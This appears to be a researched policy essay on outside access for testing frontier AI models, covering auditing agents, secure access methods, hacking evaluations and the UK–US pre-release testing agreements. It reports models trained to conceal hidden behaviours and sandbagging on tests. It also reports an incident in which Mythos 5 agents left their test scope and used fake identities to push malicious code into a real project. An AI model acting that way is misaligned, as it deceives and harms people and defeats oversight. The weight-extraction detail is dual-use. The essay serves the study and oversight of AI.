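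AI agents can replay the game many times, which people can't do once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. In one example, the agent used interpretability to come to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. Interpretability and a search of the training data mattered most for winning. However, Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on other models.

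A larger experiment gave the opposite result. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

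With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box, meaning they required no view inside the model, and had success rates of 52% to 58%. One gave the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. Another asked it to write the user's next message instead of its own, and the third supplied the first words of the model's reply. In each case a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without those prompts, the same tools did no better than chat.

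White-box tools did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 47% on average. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they made the agent slightly less successful than chat alone. One tool pushed the model's activations towards honesty, but the model then often admitted to faults it didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

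How useful each tool was depended on the hidden behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 attempts with chat, in eight with a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model, and in 15 with the best black-box tools. Another model gave Anthropic researchers only praise. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent worked out the behaviour from there.

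AuditBench is good evidence that deep access is of little use to an investigator who can't interpret what it reveals, but weaker evidence that the access itself is worthless. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. But the agent ran on a small model, and according to the AuditBench paper, the help built around a tool mattered as much as the tool itself, though this may change as agents become more capable. Narrow training of this kind also leaves unusually clear traces, so hidden behaviour that developed by accident may be harder to find.

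Black-box access, as the term is used here, also includes more than an ordinary account allows. Someone using a chat window can't remove the chat format or write the start of the model's reply. A tester might need the developer's permission to use the most successful black-box tools, even though these tools reveal nothing about the model's internals.

AuditBench cites another 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A model able to recognise tests would pose the same problem for a government tester, and Charnock and colleagues recommend access to activations partly for that reason.

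### Can developers give deep access safely?

Developers object that deep access could leak their most valuable assets. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards, and the developer could never recall the copy. Testers who work for several companies may unintentionally carry trade secrets from one to another. Training data and logs may contain personal information. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

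Some of these risks begin well short of white-box access. Outsiders have used the probabilities that an API reports to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the width of its layers. Activations can reveal more. A layer multiplies the activations coming into it, x, by a matrix of weights, W, to give y = Wx. A tester who recorded enough different pairs of x and y could put them side by side in matrices X and Y and solve for the weights:

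W = YX⁻¹

An interface can leak a model's weights without displaying them. Casper and colleagues conclude that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for security, because sharing a small subset may be harmless, while other data may reveal the rest. They suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having a third party settle disputes.

Their main technical remedy is "de facto white-box access." The model stays on the developer's servers, and the tester sends in programs that may use its weights, activations and gradients but cannot copy the weights out. In one version, the tester develops the programs on a mock model, then submits them to run on the real one. This addresses most of the worry about outright theft but does less for the tester's independence, since the developer runs the servers and might see every test. Designing such an interface to be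 flexible and secure was still an open research problem in 2024.

A more familiar solution is a secure room at the company's offices, where evaluators could work on monitored computers under confidentiality agreements, with penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a "clean team" studies a rival's confidential records in isolation from the people who could exploit them. These precedents make a persuasive case that secure rooms can protect trade secrets. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies already tolerate a larger risk of leaks, because they regularly hire one another's researchers.

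Testers also have secrets, such as unpublished test questions, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that also stop the developer from watching. Privacy-preserving tools aim to protect both sides. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot see what happens inside it. In principle, the developer could load its model and the tester its questions, and only the agreed results would come out. Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical method that could let a developer prove a statement about its model, such as a test score, without revealing anything else.

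These tools are not ready for routine use on the largest models. OpenMined, which develops such software, has tried enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips with Anthropic and UK AISI, but by January 2026 only on small systems that were not in commercial use. According to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves still required all parties to be online at the same time, and privacy-preserving tools in general needed to be more efficient for very large computations.

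The objections therefore apply most strongly to handing over a copy of the weights, which few audits need, and less to controlled access on the developer's premises or servers, where the main drawbacks are staff time and the risk of embarrassing findings. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that a developer could sometimes offer less than full access without making the audit much less effective, since a single hidden layer provided most of the benefit in lie detection. But the first layer also mattered in detecting falsified answers, so someone has to decide in advance which questions the audit should answer.

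## What can be tested only with the developer's help?

A government cannot buy or download some of the models it most wants to examine. These include unreleased models, models that only the developer's staff use, models supplied only to chosen organisations, and versions of closed models without safeguards. A public tester can examine them only with the developer's consent, usually under a voluntary agreement.

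### Unreleased and internal models

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI calls a model Critical if it can, without human help, find and build working attacks on many well-defended real systems, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. It had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one step lower. At best, a tester with a customer's account could have examined GPT-5.6 Sol and learned little about Astra.

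By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

A model can also cause harm while only its developer is using it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives an example from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models exploited systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

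OpenAI says that its staff cannot use a model like GPT-6 Astra until it has passed an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as the company intends. OpenAI says it also monitors everything the model does, including its written reasoning. An outsider can't check either claim from a customer's account, because customers can't see the tools and permissions the model has inside the company. Checking them would require access to the model and to records of its use, which an embedded evaluator might get.

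### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to chosen organisations. Ordinary Claude accounts offered only less capable models. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and published its findings six days after the announcement. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a small company network.

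Canada, France, Japan and several other countries have similar institutes, but they had to rely on what the British and Americans reported. Testing open-weight models would not have helped them much. UK AISI cautions that its estimate of the gap between open and closed models can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

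The institute later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, so even the few outsiders with access had to keep track of more than one version.

### What a refusal hides

After release, anyone can buy access to a closed model, but its safeguards may hide what it can do. In OpenAI's tests of whether its models could be tricked into giving forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

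Suppose that, without safeguards, an older model could do half the tasks in a test and a newer one could do 90%. If each model refused at those rates regardless of the task, the success rates a customer would see are:

older model: 0.50 × (1 − 0.59) ≈ 21%

newer model: 0.90 × (1 − 0.915) ≈ 8%

The more dangerous model would look less than half as capable. Long tasks make this worse, because one refusal can end the attempt. If a model had a 5% chance of refusing at each step, it would only get through all 32 steps of an attack without refusing about 19% of the time (0.95³²), however skilled it was.

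OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk. A safety tester who sends many hacking requests may look like an attacker and so get a more cautious model than most customers do.

Developers therefore often supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. A developer that only reduces them can switch off the classifiers, which are separate filters that watch for misuse, but leave the refusals it trained into the model. UK AISI tested models like this in July 2026. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes UK AISI's report on those tests as saying that the models "were not helpful-only variants". If such a model fails a task, the cause may be its trained refusals rather than a lack of ability.

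### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published the clearest example so far of a result that required a developer's help. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

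| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models worked without human help, and the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

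GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of a high success rate on this network, with a 95% lower bound of about 78% (0.05^(1/12)). Its performance against a real company is much less certain. The simulation had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

Another tester's results suggest that the missing security team matters. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September, found that the model solved every task in two categories of hacking challenge but scored only 52% at evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy had no defenders to evade. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict UK AISI's findings, because the two organisations built different targets and "hardened" has no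 agreed meaning.

An ordinary account could not have produced the Zero Energy result. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI launched it around 18 November, so customers did not yet have access. After the launch, a customer could have tried to attack the same network, but only with safeguards on. Many refusals would probably have interrupted the attack, and OpenAI's terms forbid customers to bypass the safeguards. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report, warns in its abstract that the results do not reflect performance in public use, where safeguards are on.

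OpenAI had already rated both Astra models Critical, and UK AISI concluded that its results supported that rating. The public therefore doesn't have to rely on OpenAI alone for the rating. The arrangement would face a harder test if OpenAI rated a model as safe and the institute disagreed.

### Repairs before release

Early testing can also lead a developer to fix a weakness before customers get the product. Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to detect and block jailbreaks. The institutes tested them on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic deployed those models. Someone who waited for the finished product could have tested only the last version. Anthropic says findings from the collaboration helped it strengthen its protections.

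UK AISI did similar work with OpenAI between May and August 2025, testing safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI supplied models without guardrails and non-public prototypes of its safeguards. OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, so at least some of this testing came before its release. VentureBeat reports that the institute could also read ChatGPT Agent's internal reasoning.

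Most of the evidence for these repairs comes from the companies and their government partners, who all have reason to present the work as a success. NIST says CAISI's research led to "concrete security improvements" at both companies, but bases this on the companies' own blog posts. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), an opinion piece otherwise critical of the British approach, credits UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before release. It is not known how many of these the developers would have found anyway. OpenAI's outside testers, 16 researchers with relevant PhDs, sent 110 attacks to ChatGPT Agent before launch. Sixteen of the attacks exceeded the company's risk thresholds, and OpenAI used the findings to make fixes.

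Outsiders sometimes see a danger that the developer has dismissed. CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's engineers at first considered useless to an attacker. CAISI's researchers then showed that they could combine the flaws with a known technique to take over another user's agent about half the time.

### Is testing after release too late?

Testing takes days or weeks, but attackers can use a model from the day it is released. If the model can help someone cause severe harm, a tester who starts at launch may discover this only after someone has used the model that way.

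The developer of a closed model can still limit the harm from a problem found after release, but nobody can recall published weights. The Decoder quotes UK AISI as calling this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Testing an open-weight model after publication can still warn defenders and inform decisions about the next model.

Outsiders can sometimes test a product that is already on sale before its developer takes an irreversible step, such as publishing the model's weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for publishing the weights. Any developer could leave a similar gap after launch for outsiders to test the product. However, Moonshot was free to publish the weights whatever the testers found.

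One reply to the timing argument is that early access shows what a model can do, but only a check of the released product shows how well its safeguards work. The Zero Energy result supports this, because it shows that GPT-6.2 Astra is dangerous without safeguards but not how often a criminal with an ordinary account could get the same help. OpenAI's figure of 91.5% means that 8.5% of the forbidden requests in its tests got through. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would get through about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts, so the true figure could be much lower or higher, depending on how the safeguards work in the released product.

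Safeguards can be tested early, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Anthropic's classifiers, so the reply goes too far if it implies otherwise. But the developer may change a prototype before launch, and some protections can be tested properly only once they are in use. For example, the stricter refusals for high-risk accounts depend on how OpenAI judges a real customer's behaviour over time. An evaluator's account is a poor test of this because OpenAI knows it belongs to a trusted partner.

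The two kinds of test measure different things, and a government needs both for a model with dangerous abilities. If it can't do both, early testing is the better choice for open-weight models, because their users can remove the safeguards. For a closed model that earlier tests have shown to be dangerous, checking the released safeguards may be more informative than measuring its abilities again.

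### Keeping the test contained

A model without safeguards can do harm during the test. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations while it was testing their hacking ability. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten runs, the agents took 19 actions outside the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

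In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The figures imply that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These are not reliable estimates of how often the models would do so elsewhere, because later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left online. The institute also isn't certain when the agents understood that their targets were real.

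Several of the institute's choices made the incident possible, although nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. The institute had given them open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' classifiers. It had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the task made it appear that the agent could succeed only by going outside the permitted network. The institute had no system for monitoring the runs live. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

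The UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs its tests, and it resumed most of its work. The setup error in November's Zero Energy test suggests that such checks still miss mistakes, although that error gave the model extra access only inside the simulation.

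Other testers have had similar trouble. Irregular told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. One model broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. In October, American agencies led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance on securing test environments. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

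These incidents give developers a legitimate reason to ask how a tester will contain a model before agreeing to lower its safeguards. The incidents may also give developers more say over the tests. After the British incident, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

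## What do the UK and US agreements provide, and what happens when access is withheld?

The British and American governments have voluntary agreements with AI developers that give government testers early access to models, often including versions that are not on sale. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model without first giving it to UK AISI, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep other new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The institute had no legal way to obtain these models.

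### The promises at Bletchley

Early access began as a political promise at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain, the United States, the European Union and several other governments agreed with leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to work together on testing new models before and after release. The agreement was a statement of intent, with no penalty for a company that changed its mind.

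By the following spring, developers had given the institute few models to test. In April 2024 Politico reported, partly from unnamed people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta had not let the institute test their forthcoming models. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without such a test. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to testing before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a good idea but very hard to put into practice, and that the company and the institute were discussing how it might work.

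Anthropic gave the UK AI Safety Institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. The institute shared its test results with its American counterpart under a memorandum the two governments signed in April.

### The first American agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. It would receive major new models from both companies before and after release, and work with them on ways to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement summarised the memoranda but did not reproduce them.

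The British and American institutes soon published the results of two joint tests, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. They compared each model with earlier ones on biology, hacking and software development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. They cautioned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude in October, and the institutes published their results about four weeks later. They published results for o1 about two weeks after its release in December. Customers could therefore read about a problem only after launch, though the companies could learn of it before. Neither institute had the power to delay a release.

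### The British memoranda

The British government signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. It published the texts, which cover much more than testing, including the use of AI in public services. The security commitments are general promises to cooperate with UK AISI. The memoranda are not legally binding, so a company can withhold a model without breaking the law or a contract.

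The institute has sometimes received far more than such general wording suggests. According to Anthropic's September 2025 account, summarised in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), government researchers received early safeguards, systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations, classifier data and internal security information. This depth of access came from a working relationship between the two organisations, and Anthropic could reduce it at any time.

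### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in force, so it had agreements with five developers. The announcement did not mention Meta. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said the two earlier agreements now reflected "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). CAISI had renegotiated them to match the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

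NIST disclosed the arrangement in general terms. CAISI tests models before and after release, and developers often supply them with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies may take part and send comments through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. This lets testers write questions that use secret knowledge, for example about weapons, but makes the results harder to publish.

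Besides promoting safety, the agreements are meant to encourage voluntary product improvements and to inform the government about "the state of international AI competition". A company may welcome the encouragement to improve its products but still worry about how officials will use what they learn about its position against rivals.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but NIST did not list the models or the dates. The total appears to include tests done after release as well as before. NIST also did not say how many models CAISI had requested but not received, so readers cannot tell whether developers sent every important model or chose which ones to send.

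NIST left out most of the terms that would show how independent the tests are:

- how long before release a developer must provide a model, and which models count
- who chooses the version and the scope of the test
- whether the developer can stop a test or object to publication
- what happens if CAISI finds a serious danger
- how long each agreement lasts and how either side can end it

Chris Fall, CAISI's director, said in the announcement that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential. CAISI gets an unreleased model only if the developer supplies one, though it may well measure independently once it has the model. According to an unconfirmed report, NIST later removed the announcement from its website.

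### The June order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine models before release. The order describes AI as a source of national strength that also brings "new national security considerations", as quoted by R&D World.

According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, the framework expected under the order would have a developer and the government first determine whether a model in development falls within its scope. If it does, the government may have access to the model for up to 30 days before release. The framework would also set rules on confidentiality, nondisclosure, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of leaks or theft by insiders. The process for measuring a model's hacking ability is classified.

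RUSI's June analysis, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, says the order would also give the American government access to a model before any other "trusted partner", and that a classified threshold would determine which models the order covered. RUSI objects that nobody outside can see the criteria and that a company negotiating alone has little protection against political pressure. It does not object to governments examining models.

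A rule that CAISI tests first could leave UK AISI very little time. Thirty days include at most 22 working days, and Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 working days for the lowest of their three levels of access. If CAISI took 20 and UK AISI had to wait, UK AISI would have about two working days before launch. The two could avoid this by testing at the same time, as they did in 2024, or by running shorter tests, such as UK AISI's four-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

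The government intervened before the framework existed. On 12 June it used export controls to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. Later that month it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" but that the company would work with the government on a better arrangement.

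On 4 August, officials went through the framework with companies in Washington. Fortune (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the review would apply only to closed models. Most of what the public knows about the framework, apart from what is in the order, therefore comes from unnamed people.

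The secrecy could weaken a voluntary scheme. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not join because they knew too little about the scheme. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Semafor also reported that organisations from the left and right then asked the administration to release it, warning in a letter of a loss of public trust.

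The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons. Test questions and danger thresholds obviously need to be secret, because developers could train models on the questions and hostile governments could learn what worries American officials. Those risks do not explain why it would withhold the timetable or the rules on confidentiality and companies' right to appeal. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

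The British also had a practical reason to want the text, because in August it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. The British government did not respond to Axios' questions about this.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

The dispute over British access developed over six weeks in September and October. Some of the events are on the public record, while reporters attributed others to unnamed sources.

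| Date in 2026 | Event | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations | Anthropic's announcement |
| By 9 September | The Financial Times reports that UK AISI did not get the model before release | Unnamed sources; the institute's director later acknowledged the lack of access |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models from UK AISI | Unnamed sources, including a senior American official |
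| 25 September | A British official confirms Politico's report to Bloomberg | Unnamed official |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its position | Press report |
| 12 October | Britain's AI minister says the institute will keep its early access | Minister, on the record |

Anthropic also sells the same model as Fable 5.1, with different safeguards from Mythos 5.1, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 is reserved for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, who can do things that Fable's safeguards block.

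UK AISI could therefore have tested Fable 5.1 through a customer's account, but only after launch and with the safeguards on.

#### Whether it was the first time

The reports differ on how unusual this was. The Financial Times called it the first time anyone had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, says only that it was a first for Anthropic.

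Politico's April 2024 report is hard to reconcile with either claim. If it was right, several companies had not provided models before launch, and Anthropic had released Claude 3 without a British test. The episode is better described as a break in a practice Anthropic had followed since mid-2024.

#### Anthropic's explanation

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Anthropic did not publicly explain why the UK AI Security Institute was outside the first group.

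The restriction to American organisations does not fully explain why access was withheld. Ticong points out that Anthropic had also limited the previous model, Mythos 5, to selected American organisations after a US government review, yet UK AISI was allowed to test it. Either something changed after that, or Anthropic made an exception for Mythos 5 that it did not repeat.

Pressure from Washington is one possible cause. Unnamed British officials told the Financial Times that they feared American companies were becoming protectionist and aligning themselves with the Trump administration. Anthropic also said that wider access would depend on coordination with the US government. But UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same week, so there was apparently no complete ban on sharing advanced American models.

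Another possible reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 is the institute's own security. In August, the institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic then paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its containment and monitoring, according to Ticong. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not linked the incident to its decision on Mythos 5.1.

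Pressure from Washington is a more likely explanation than the incident, because later reports described a White House request that fits what Anthropic did. The incident may also have contributed. OpenAI continued to send models after the same incident, but it had less reason to hesitate because its model had taken only two of the 19 unauthorised actions.

Anthropic and the institute maintained relations. In September, Anthropic was still reviewing the institute's transcripts of the Mythos 5 tests. In October, the institute published its own study of the model's behaviour (AISI, 2026) and referred readers to a separate analysis by Anthropic.

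#### Reactions in Britain and elsewhere

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said the institute still worked closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and mentioned the recent Astra test. It added that no country could deal with the risks alone.

The Next Web collected blunter comments from social media. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, a model sent only to CAISI would not reach the institute with more capacity. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory, because an institute that depends on developers volunteering access "has no teeth".

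Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expected more such decisions. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and could see a British-led network that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's rules on online speech, but no one reported that these rules had influenced Anthropic or the White House.

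The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but Bloomberg reported that it still lacked access to Mythos 5.1. ENISA was therefore testing the previous model while approved American organisations used the new one.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request is therefore fairly well supported, with an unnamed source in each country, although neither government has published it.

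The senior American official who spoke to Politico gave two reasons: the developers were American companies, and the White House wanted to protect American systems before partners received the models. The Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports the second reason.

The security reason has some merit, because a model that is good at hacking may find flaws in software that American agencies use, and the agencies would want to fix them before more people had the model. UK AISI's incident in July also showed that even a careful government laboratory could lose control of a test. But this reason supports a short delay while officials fix the flaws. It is less convincing when the developer is about to sell the model to the public, because customers will soon have it too, and British systems may use the same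 vulnerable software.

The official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". UK AISI's access to Astra and Mythos 5 seems to contradict this unless the Americans had finished their own tests first. The two governments have not published when each received the models.

OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. The White House did not reply to either outlet. According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far.

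It is unclear which models the request kept from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects it with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. The article describes Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. Other reports do not confirm this, and Stan's only example of a model Anthropic had withheld is Mythos 5.1.

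#### Why companies might comply

The White House made a request, and no report suggests it issued a legal order. The companies still had reasons to comply. RUSI had observed in June that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded", and the companies had recently seen the government use export controls against Anthropic.

RUSI also saw commercial reasons for companies to give the American government early access. Doing so may help them win its contracts, and trusted-partner status may be commercially valuable in itself. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military and surveillance uses of its models. RUSI argued that a company in this position has little power to refuse a voluntary request. It thought an industry-wide standard would help companies resist, because no company would have to refuse alone.

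This argument explains how a government can influence access without passing a law. It also suggests that "developer-granted" can be slightly misleading, because a developer may want to grant access but feel unable to. The argument came before the White House request, so it is not evidence of why either company acted as it did.

### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

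Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release. He said Britain had worked closely with the United States to preserve its access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change, though he credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles.

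The British explanation is therefore on the record, but the American one is not. Officials in Washington may have finished the security work they wanted to do first, or yielded to British diplomacy. In the first case, the British could expect a similar delay with the next very capable model, but in the second, they might avoid one for as long as relations between the two governments stayed good.

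Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access was restored, which matches the time between the Politico report on 24 September and the Telegraph report on 11 October. The White House may have made its request before 24 September, and may have withdrawn it before the Telegraph found out. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days, but this assumes the request, or something like it, explains Anthropic's decision.

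The reversal allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to share models with UK AISI but did not require them to. OpenAI shared GPT-6.2 Astra, which the institute tested in November, about a week before its launch. This is good evidence that OpenAI was again able to share models with the institute. It does not show whether Anthropic was too, or whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But he added that a country relying on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

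### Britain's position without legal powers

UK AISI needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model and, as the events of September showed, may also need the American government's. It cannot legally compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving it that power would require legislation. The memoranda could not help, because they were not binding and the American government was not a party to them.

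When the institute cannot test a model itself, it could try to rely on results from its American partner, CAISI, as other countries relied on British and American findings about Claude Mythos Preview. But Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that American officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, have told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Cairncross's office reportedly made the September request. Britain might still receive results privately, but the public would not see them.

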